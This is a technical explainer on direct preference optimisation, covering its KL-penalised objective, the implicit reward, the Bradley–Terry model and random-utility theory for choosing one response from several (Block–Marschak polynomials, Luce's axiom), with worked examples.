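# Choosing one response from several under direct preference optimisation

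## The setting: prompts, responses and recorded choices

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on records of which responses people preferred. A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation, the response. For most prompts, nobody can write a formula that scores responses, but people can usually read two responses and say which is better, and DPO uses these judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

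In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a numerical score that agrees as well as possible with the recorded preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses and is adjusted to favour those that score well. DPO instead adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers can still compute a reward from those probabilities afterwards.

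DPO usually learns from choices between two responses, but annotators often see more than two. It is a separate question what a model trained on pairs implies about the choice of one response from three, four or nine, and answering it requires care about who is choosing and from which responses.

### What the annotator records

A prompt might ask why the sky is blue. Response A is accurate and short, response B is accurate but rambles, and response C is wrong. An annotator (a paid worker, a user of the product, or nowadays another language model) reads the prompt and some or all of the responses, and records a judgement.

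The annotator's choice can be recorded in four forms: the winner of two responses, the best of K responses, the best k of K in order with the rest unranked, or a full ranking of all K. These forms differ considerably in how much information they give. With four responses, naming the best has 4 possible outcomes, ordering the top two has 12, and ranking all four has 24. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, write all four forms as an ordered list of length k drawn from the set of responses shown. A list of length one names a single winner, and when the set has only two responses, this is the familiar pairwise comparison.

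Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, because an annotator reads the prompt only once and more options make better use of that reading. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people could not give fine-grained numbers consistently. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank between four and nine responses, then split each ranking into pairs. The ranking A, B, C becomes three records (A over B, A over C, B over C), and a ranking of nine becomes 36. Because pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, the team kept them together in training.

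Developers still usually reduce preference data to pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the most common way to collect preferences is a graded scale, for instance from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better", but that developers mostly discard the grades and keep only which response was preferred. (A scale with an even number of steps rules out ties, and none of the four forms above can record them.) In many academic studies, as Tang and Feng point out, a reward model scores several responses and the researchers keep only the top and the bottom one. Image generators, the exception most people have encountered, show several pictures for one prompt, and the companies behind them train on which one the user selected.

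A "chosen" response is only better than the alternatives on the screen. Lambert notes that every response in a comparison may be incorrect, and that a model can still learn from the label. The choices are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues report that the researchers on the 2019 project, picking from sets of four, agreed with each other about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, where random guessing would give 25%. Even after a screening test and detailed instructions, the annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. So a theory of these records can only give the probability that an annotator will pick each response.

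### The policy and what training asks of it

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. The distribution π is called the policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, normally one already fine-tuned on examples. The reward r(x, y) is a number that represents how good the response is.

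Training should raise the reward without letting the policy wander too far from where it began, and this needs a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

For each response one takes the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed, and then averages over the responses that the new policy produces. The result is zero if the policies agree and positive otherwise. With it one can state the objective that RLHF and DPO share:

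maximise over π: E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The objective is to maximise the average reward of the model's responses over the prompts in the training set, minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from π_ref to increase reward.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because the annotators judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

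A numerical example illustrates the trade-off. For simplicity, it makes the unrealistic assumption that the model can produce only A, B and C. Their rewards are 1.39, 0.69 and 0 (the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1), the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and β is 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
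|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A policy that always produces A earns the most reward, but it scores lower on the objective than the untrained policy because A was rare to begin with and the penalty for making it certain is large. No policy scores higher than the compromise, as the exact solution of the objective confirms.

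### From rewards to choices between two

The objective takes the reward as given, but annotators supply choices. Something has to connect the two, and almost everywhere it is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the annotator sees y₁ and y₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that she prefers y₁ as

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator shows that the probability depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). This difference is the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂, and Ouyang and colleagues interpret their reward model's output in the same way. With the rewards above, A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. The odds are two to one, so the difference between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

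Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt therefore does not change the model's predictions. Since rewards have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the example responses written by their annotators had an average reward of zero.

The Bradley–Terry model also restricts which combinations of preferences are possible. If the odds that annotators prefer A to B are two to one, and the odds that they prefer B to C are two to one, the odds multiply, so the model requires them to prefer A to C four times in five. It cannot describe annotators who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a drawback of the assumption, which confines RLHF to transitive preferences that a single number per response can express. According to Lambert, most preference tuning of language models still uses Bradley–Terry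 models.

### Choosing is not sampling

This setting involves two sets of probabilities that are easy to confuse. The policy gives the probability that the model produces a response, out of everything it could write, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that an annotator picks a response from the few she is shown.

In one task that Ziegler and colleagues set, the model continued a passage by 24 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,257. There were more than 10¹¹² possible continuations, and the annotator saw four. Sampling from the model determines which responses the annotator sees. In the standard recipe for DPO, for example, the reference policy generates both responses in each pair. The annotator then compares the responses without considering how often the model would have produced them.

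The policy's probabilities also disagree with the annotator's preferences after rescaling. The compromise policy produces B 50% of the time and A 40% of the time, yet the annotator, shown both, prefers A two times in three. Ignoring C and rescaling gives 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B, which still makes the wrong response the favourite. B is common in the policy's output because it was five times as common as A in the reference policy's output, and the penalty preserved some of that advantage. Training on preferences raised A's probability fourfold and left B's unchanged. A prediction of the annotator's choice has to start from these ratios of new probability to old.

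### Choice probabilities and coherence

Describing choices among more than two responses requires a few more terms, most of them from the study of consumer choice in economics and marketing. The *choice set*, S, is the set of responses the annotator sees together. The *choice probability* P(y | S; x) is the probability that she picks y from S given prompt x. A *choice rule* is a formula that takes the rewards of the responses in S and returns a choice probability for each. The Bradley–Terry formula is a choice rule for sets of two responses.

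Using a choice rule assumes that the prompt and the choice set affect the annotator's pick only through the rewards of the responses shown, as Tang and Feng state explicitly. If two sets have the same rewards, the rule must give them the same probabilities, regardless of the responses' wording.

When an annotator ranks all the responses, the ranking can be modelled with a *ranking distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible order of the responses. Three responses A, B and C have six possible orders. The distribution can describe a single annotator whose order varies from one occasion to the next, or a crowd in which each person has a fixed order and the probabilities show how common each order is. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats an annotator's recorded ranking as one draw from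 such a distribution, with a formula that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two responses.

A probability distribution over rankings determines every choice probability. The probability of picking A from {A, B} is the total probability of the orders that put A above B, which are ABC, ACB and CAB. The probability of picking A from {A, B, C} is the total probability of ABC and ACB, the orders that put A first. Tang and Feng compute the probability of an ordered top k in the same way, by adding the probabilities of all complete orders compatible with it.

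Choice probabilities for pairs, sets and rankings are *coherent* when they all follow from one ranking distribution. Suppose someone predicts that the annotator will pick A from {A, B} with probability two thirds, and from {A, B, C} with probability three quarters. No ranking distribution gives both probabilities, because every ranking that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B. Adding C to the set therefore cannot raise the probability of picking A.

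Each of those two predictions looks reasonable alone, and a method that used one formula for pairs and another for larger sets could easily make both. This raises three questions about a model trained by DPO. What reward do the policy's probabilities define? What must we add to the Bradley–Terry model, which covers only pairs, to use that reward to predict a choice from {A, B, C}? And are the resulting predictions for pairs, sets and rankings consistent with each other?

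## How a policy's probabilities define an implicit reward

For any given reward, the objective of RLHF and DPO has a single best policy, which a short formula gives exactly. DPO uses that formula in reverse, starting from a policy and recovering the reward for which that policy would be the best.

### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the responses that π produces. To maximise it, Rafailov and colleagues follow earlier work in reinforcement learning and begin by taking out the factor −β. The reward then appears as r/β, which is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so the two terms merge into one:

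objective = −β · E_{y∼π} [ log ( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities in the denominator do not add up to one across all responses. Their sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

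objective = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

The three-response example from the previous section confirms this. With rewards of ln 4, ln 2 and 0 and β = 0.5, the multipliers are 16, 4 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 by these gives 1.6, 2 and 0.4, which add up to Z = 4. Dividing by Z gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which is the compromise policy. Its score is β log Z, or 0.69, as in the table.

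For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach π* by trial and error.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Anyone with both models can compute it, because each model assigns a probability to any response. The second term still contains the intractable sum, but its value is the same for every response to the prompt.

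The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels if the choice rule depends only on differences in reward, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The rule then gives the same probabilities from the implicit rewards as from the full ones. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) carry out the derivation for any rule in which the probability that one response beats another is a non-decreasing function of the difference in reward. They call the implicit reward the "induced reward". The term does matter if the rule has an absolute standard. For example, if annotators reject every response with a reward below 1, adding 5 to all the rewards can change which responses they reject, so predicting their choices requires Z(x).

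The log ratio in the implicit reward comes from the KL penalty, not from the Bradley–Terry model. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalise the penalty and the model of human choice separately. Other penalties lead to other reward formulas, and some of the choice models let annotators abstain. They prove that any valid combination of reward formula and loss is compatible with any of their choice models.

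### The loss

Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives DPO's prediction for a pair:

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ( β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which converts log-odds into a probability. Training looks for the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. If y_w is the winner of a recorded pair and y_l the loser, the loss to minimise is

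L_DPO = −E_(x, y_w, y_l) [ log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

Developers fit an ordinary reward model with the same loss, using the model's score in place of the implicit reward. The reference policy stays fixed throughout training. The policy being trained starts out identical to it, so at first every implicit reward is zero, every predicted probability is one half, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per pair.

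A training step on one recorded pair pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down. The size of the push is β times the probability, under the current policy's implicit reward, that y_l is preferred to y_w, so pairs that the implicit reward already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weighting, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into one repeated word.

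### Three responses and their odds

In a more realistic version of the example, A, B and C are only a small part of what the model can write. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, and the trained policy with probabilities 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02. As before, β is 0.5. The choice weight is the exponential of the implicit reward, which equals (π/π_ref) raised to the power β.

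| Response | π_ref | π | π/π_ref | Implicit reward | Choice weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.71 |

The choice weights of responses A, B and C are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds between two responses are the ratio of their weights, so A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5. The probabilities for a choice among all three at once depend on a further assumption.

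Under the reference policy, response A was a quarter as common as response B. The trained policy produces them equally often, yet it predicts that annotators will choose A over B two times in three. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, DPO predicts a win for the response whose probability relative to the other's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy.

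If annotators do choose A over B two times in three, training makes no net correction on this pair. Each record of A winning has a weight of 1/3, and each record of B winning has a weight of 2/3 in the opposite direction, but A wins twice as often, so the effects cancel.

The odds depend on β as well as on the two policies. Doubling β to 1 without changing the policy squares every choice weight, so the ratio becomes 16 : 4 : 1.

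| Pair | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B over C | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A over C | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

For a trained model, β affects the confidence of the predicted choices but not the order of the responses, so calculating choice probabilities requires the β used in training. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default in their experiments and 0.5 for summarisation. To express odds of two to one, a policy has to raise the probability of one response relative to the other by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 4 when β is 0.5 and 1,024 when β is 0.1. Doubling β after training makes the predictions more confident, whereas doubling it before training makes the policy move less, because the annotators' choices and the reward differences fitted to them stay the same.

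In the optimal policy, the log-odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ are the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. For A and B this is −1.39 + 1.39 = 0, so the optimal policy produces them equally often. If the reference policy were any less likely to produce A, the optimal policy would produce B more often than A, even though annotators prefer A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They conclude that DPO rests on a hidden assumption, that the optimal policy produces the preferred response more often, and that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives wherever this assumption fails.

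The derivation does not support so strong a conclusion, because it does not require the optimal policy to produce A more often than B. If annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can take any form, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's log-odds match those of RLHF's optimal policy, whichever response those log-odds favour. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy favouring the worse response can be RLHF's best trade-off between reward and penalty. They are right to warn, though, that in practice the DPO loss can fall while the model still produces the worse response more often.

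### One policy for every class of rewards

Two rewards are in the same class if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Rewards in the same class give the same choice probabilities under Bradley–Terry and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class contains exactly one reward of the form β log [π/π_ref], provided that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Restricting rewards to this form therefore does not limit which annotator preferences they can express under Bradley–Terry.

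Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives the implicit reward of the optimal policy. The class contains only one implicit reward. If two policies' implicit rewards differed by f(x), one policy's probabilities would all be exp(f(x)/β) times the other's. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so that factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero.

Suppose the annotators' rewards for A, B and C are again 1.39, 0.69 and 0. For these rewards to produce the trained policy in the table, Z must be 2, so β log Z is 0.35. Subtracting this from each reward gives the implicit rewards 1.04, 0.35 and −0.35. Adding 10 to all the annotators' rewards would also raise β log Z by 10, so the implicit rewards would not change.

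The theorem also applies in the other direction: any policy with positive probabilities has an implicit reward, even if nobody trained it on preferences. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal contracts has an implicit reward that is high for text resembling a contract. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy's implicit reward is the annotators' reward. That depends on how the annotators choose and on what the data contain.

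### When it is the annotators' reward

DPO assumes that each response has a single reward that accounts for all its comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that replacing pairwise preferences with individual rewards is an approximation, which RLHF also makes. Wills and colleagues give an exact test for whether such rewards exist. For any three responses, the test adds the log-odds that annotators choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. A Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if this sum is zero for every three responses. In the example, the sum is ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 4 = 0.

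Circular preferences fail this test, but so do some preferences that rank the responses consistently. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 2/3. The sum is ln 2, so no reward fits these preferences, and a larger network would not help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then settles on the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With equal numbers of comparisons, these are about 0.61 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.72 for A over C. All three differ from the true value of 2/3, and the size of the errors depends on the mix of comparisons.

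Even when Bradley–Terry holds, the guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues prove covers only the pairs that annotators compared. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C do fix the odds between A and C, because B connects them. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with a fourth response, the data don't determine how the two pairs compare with each other. The network will still assign some difference in reward between them, but that difference comes from how the network generalises.

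Pairwise comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. If A, B and C all fell to a tenth of their trained probabilities, every prediction in the example would stay the same, and the lost probability would go to responses that no annotator has seen. The difference in implicit reward between A and B also has no finite best value if A wins every comparison with B in the data, because the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of A winning approaches 1. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO's implicit rewards drift towards infinity in this way, sometimes until even the preferred responses have almost no probability.

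Bradley–Terry can also hold for reasons unrelated to human judgement. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds automatically when one process generates all the winners and another, independently, generates all the losers. This happens when developers label a strong model's outputs "good" and a weak model's outputs "bad". The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing the response to the weak model's. This reward may be useful, but it measures how likely the response is to have come from the strong model rather than the weak one, and it tracks quality only to the extent that the strong model writes better.

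The derivation also assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so it can express only some implicit rewards. Their smallest counterexample has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy that produces them in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0 and produces all three equally often. Because θ is the only parameter, the policy cannot make the first response more common without making the second, which is the best, rarer. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ to match the annotators' preference for the first. This lowers the average reward below its level before training, even with unlimited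 data from annotators who follow Bradley–Terry exactly. One parameter is an extreme case, and the analysis applies to large β, where the policy stays close to the reference.

### Other prompts and rare responses

Because β log Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt, implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes. In both versions of the example, A has a reward of 1.39, but its implicit reward is 0.69 in the first, where its probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4, and 1.04 in the second, where it rose from 0.01 to 0.08. If these were two different prompts, comparing the implicit rewards would wrongly suggest that the second answer was better.

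The term that drops out is a kind of average of the reward over the reference policy's responses, weighted towards the best of them. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as the value of the reference policy at that prompt. The implicit reward is the reward minus this value. *From r to Q* (2024) makes the same point in the language of reinforcement learning, where such a difference is called an "advantage". A good answer therefore earns a lower implicit reward on a prompt that the reference policy already handled well than on one it handled poorly.

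If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy never produces it either, because doing so would incur an infinite penalty. The implicit reward is then the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but they often assign tiny probabilities, and the implicit reward depends only on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. A response can therefore have a high implicit reward even if neither policy would realistically ever produce it. For example, if a response's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion and β = 0.5, its choice weight is about 32, against 2.83 for A. Under DPO, the predicted odds that it beats A are then 11 to 1.

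A single token can add more to a response's implicit reward than all the other tokens combined. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the implicit reward as the sum over the response's tokens of β log [π/π_ref]. With β = 0.5, a token whose probability rises from one in a million under the reference model to one in a hundred under the policy adds 4.6 to the sum. If a hundred other tokens each become 1% more likely, together they add about 0.5.

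Sometimes the reference policy is unavailable because a developer released only the trained model. *Reward Auditor* describes the usual fallback, which is to set π_ref to 1 for every response and score responses by the trained policy's probability alone. In the example, the trained policy produces A and B equally often, so the fallback gives them equal scores, and the predicted probability that A wins falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Rafailov and colleagues lacked a reference policy before training, because the responses in their dialogue dataset came from an unknown model. They built a substitute by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses.

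## From pairs to sets: what pairwise preferences leave open

In the running example, the implicit reward gives the odds for every pair. Annotators choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and A over C four times in five. These pairwise probabilities alone do not determine how often annotators would choose A if they saw all three responses at once.

### Identical pairs, different choices from three

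Two groups of annotators can have the same pairwise preferences but choose differently from three responses. Suppose half of one group ranks the responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The halves disagree on every pair, so every pair is tied. Given all three responses, half the annotators choose A and half choose C. Nobody chooses B, because it is everybody's second choice. In the other group, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair is again tied, but a third of the annotators choose B from the three.

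The Bradley–Terry model fits both crowds' pairwise preferences exactly, with equal rewards for the three responses. DPO trained on unlimited pairwise comparisons would therefore learn the same implicit reward from either crowd, and no number of comparisons would be enough to tell which crowd supplied them.

The running example leaves the same kind of freedom. Consider two groups of fifteen annotators, sorted by how they rank the responses (ABC means A first, then B, then C):

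| | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Second group | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In each group, ten annotators prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C and twelve prefer A to C, as in the example. When asked for the best of the three, seven members of the first group choose A, five choose B and three choose C. In the second group, ten choose A, five choose B and none choose C.

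Between seven and ten of the fifteen annotators rank A first. The number can't exceed ten because anyone who ranks A first must prefer it to B, and only ten do. Five annotators prefer B to A and three prefer C to A, so at most eight rank something above A, and at least seven rank it first. B can get at most five first-place votes, so A is the favourite in any case, and only its margin is uncertain.

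In a larger set even that much is in doubt. Suppose annotators see A with eight other responses, all tied with one another and each as weak as C, so that each beats A one time in five. If the same fifth of the annotators prefers all eight to A, the other four fifths choose A. But an annotator prefers 1.6 of the eight to A on average, so every annotator could prefer at least one of them, in which case nobody would choose A. The pairwise probabilities are the same in both cases. Sets this large occur in practice, as the InstructGPT annotators ranked up to nine responses at a time.

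### Pairwise probabilities that fit no ranking distribution

So far, more than one ranking distribution has fit the same pairwise preferences, but sometimes none does. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability t. The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds around the cycle to sum to zero, so 3 ln[t/(1 − t)] = 0, and the only solution is t = 1/2.

A ranking distribution allows more. No single order can satisfy all three of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because they form a circle. No order can violate all three either, because the reverse preferences also form a circle. Every order therefore satisfies one or two of them. The average number satisfied, over all the orders in the distribution, is the sum of the three probabilities, which gives the inequality

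1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

In the cycle the sum is 3t, so t must lie between 1/3 and 2/3 if the preferences come from a mixture of orders. An equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB gives t = 2/3, and an equal mixture of the reversed orders gives t = 1/3. An annotator who judged one pair on accuracy, the next on length and the third on tone could produce t = 0.9, which is outside this range.

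For three responses, the inequality is sufficient as well as necessary, so whenever it holds, some ranking distribution produces the three probabilities. The sum in the running example is 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/5, or about 1.53. The previous section described annotators who choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 2/3. No reward fits these probabilities, but a ranking distribution does, because the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3, or 5/3. Coherence is therefore a weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B and B beats C nine times in ten, A must beat C at least eight times in ten under a ranking distribution, and with probability exactly 81/82 under the Bradley–Terry model.

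The number of conditions grows with the number of responses. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) reports that nobody has a complete list of them for more than seven items. Eight items have only 40,320 possible orders, but a complete list would contain at least 488,602,996 inequalities. In *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, Doignon and Saito (2022) consider a manageable description out of reach because a closely related problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method for it is known or expected.

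### Conditions on choices from every set

The conditions become much simpler if one knows the choice probabilities for every set, from the pairs up to the full set. The trick is to work with a finer quantity. Let q(y, T) be the total probability of the orders in which y is the best member of T and everything outside T ranks above y. In any order where y is the best of S, the responses that rank at or below y form exactly one such set T, and T contains S. Adding up the possibilities gives

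P(y | S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} q(y, T)

One can solve these equations for q by adding and subtracting choice probabilities alternately:

q(y, T) = Σ_{S ⊇ T} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} · P(y | S)

Here |S| is the number of responses in S. The sums on the right are the Block–Marschak polynomials. If a ranking distribution exists, each of them is a probability and cannot be negative. With three responses, those for A are:

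| T | Polynomial for A | Orders whose probability it gives |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | P(A from ABC) | ABC, ACB |
| {A, B} | P(A from AB) − P(A from ABC) | CAB |
| {A, C} | P(A from AC) − P(A from ABC) | BAC |
| {A} | 1 − P(A from AB) − P(A from AC) + P(A from ABC) | BCA, CBA |

The second and third rows express the rule that adding a response to the set cannot make annotators choose A more often. The opening section's incoherent forecast, in which annotators pick A from {A, B} with probability 2/3 and from {A, B, C} with probability 3/4, gives −1/12 in the second row. The last row gives a lower bound on how often annotators choose A from all three responses. If A beats B nine times in ten and C nine times in ten in pairwise comparisons, annotators must choose A from the three at least eight times in ten.

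Falmagne proved in 1978 that these conditions are sufficient. If every polynomial is non-negative and the choice probabilities for each set add up to one, some ranking distribution produces all of those probabilities. Sources differ on who proved that the conditions are necessary. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Block and Marschak's 1959 discussion paper, *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, which appeared in print in 1960. According to Doignon and Saito, Block and Marschak proved necessity for sets T with two members, and Falmagne extended the proof to the rest.

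A later proof by Fiorini, which Doignon and Saito present, makes the theorem easier to understand. It uses a network whose nodes are sets of responses. A ranking is a route that starts at the full set, drops the top response, then the next, and so on until the set is empty. The number q(y, T) is the share of traffic on the step that drops y from T. The equations make the traffic into each node equal the traffic out, and a standard theorem on flows guarantees that any non-negative traffic of this kind is a mixture of complete routes, and therefore of rankings. The network has one step for each pairing of a response with a set containing it, which makes 12 steps for three responses and 1,024 for eight. Davis-Stober and colleagues use networks like this to test pairwise probabilities without the enormous list of inequalities.

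Even complete choice data can leave the rankings uncertain. With a fourth response D, an equal mixture of the rankings ABCD and BADC gives the same choice probabilities for every set as an equal mixture of ABDC and BACD. In both mixtures, A and B each rank first half the time, and C and D each rank last half the time. The mixtures differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and a single choice from a set cannot reveal that.

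Preference data sets for language models cover few of the possible sets of responses. Eight responses form 247 sets of two or more, and an annotator normally sees one or a few of them. Coherence rules out some predictions, but a developer with pairwise data needs a further assumption to get a numerical prediction for {A, B, C}.

### Luce's axiom and the softmax rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the usual assumption in 1959. Let M be the full set of responses and S any part of it. Luce's choice axiom is

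P(y | S) = P(y | M) / Σ_{z ∈ S} P(z | M)

Under the axiom, narrowing the set from M to S doesn't change the relative popularity of the options that remain. Suppose annotators choose A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If C is removed, the axiom implies that A and B keep their ratio of 4 to 2, so annotators choose A over B two times in three.

Dividing the axiom for y by the axiom for another response z cancels the denominator, so the ratio P(y | S)/P(z | S) is the same in every choice set that contains both responses. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In social choice theory, the same name refers to a different condition, which requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two.

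IIA carries the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to sets in a few lines. Write w(y) for exp r(x, y). The ratio in any set equals the ratio in the pair, which the Bradley–Terry model supplies:

P(y | S) / P(z | S) = P(y | {y, z}) / P(z | {y, z}) = w(y) / w(z)

Hold z fixed and multiply through by P(z | S). Then P(y | S) is w(y) times a factor, P(z | S)/w(z), that does not depend on y. The probabilities of all the responses in S must add up to one, which determines the factor and leaves

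P(y | S) = w(y) / Σ_{z ∈ S} w(z)

This is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit model. The derivation assumes that no choice probability is zero or one, because otherwise some ratios would be undefined. Yellott (1977) makes the same assumption in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

Luce's axiom implies the Bradley–Terry model for pairs, but the Bradley–Terry model does not imply the axiom. The first crowd in this section is a counterexample. In pairs, its members choose A and B equally often, but from all three responses they choose A half the time and never choose B. Giving every preference order a small positive probability would remove the zeros, but the ratio of A to B would still differ between the pair and the set of three.

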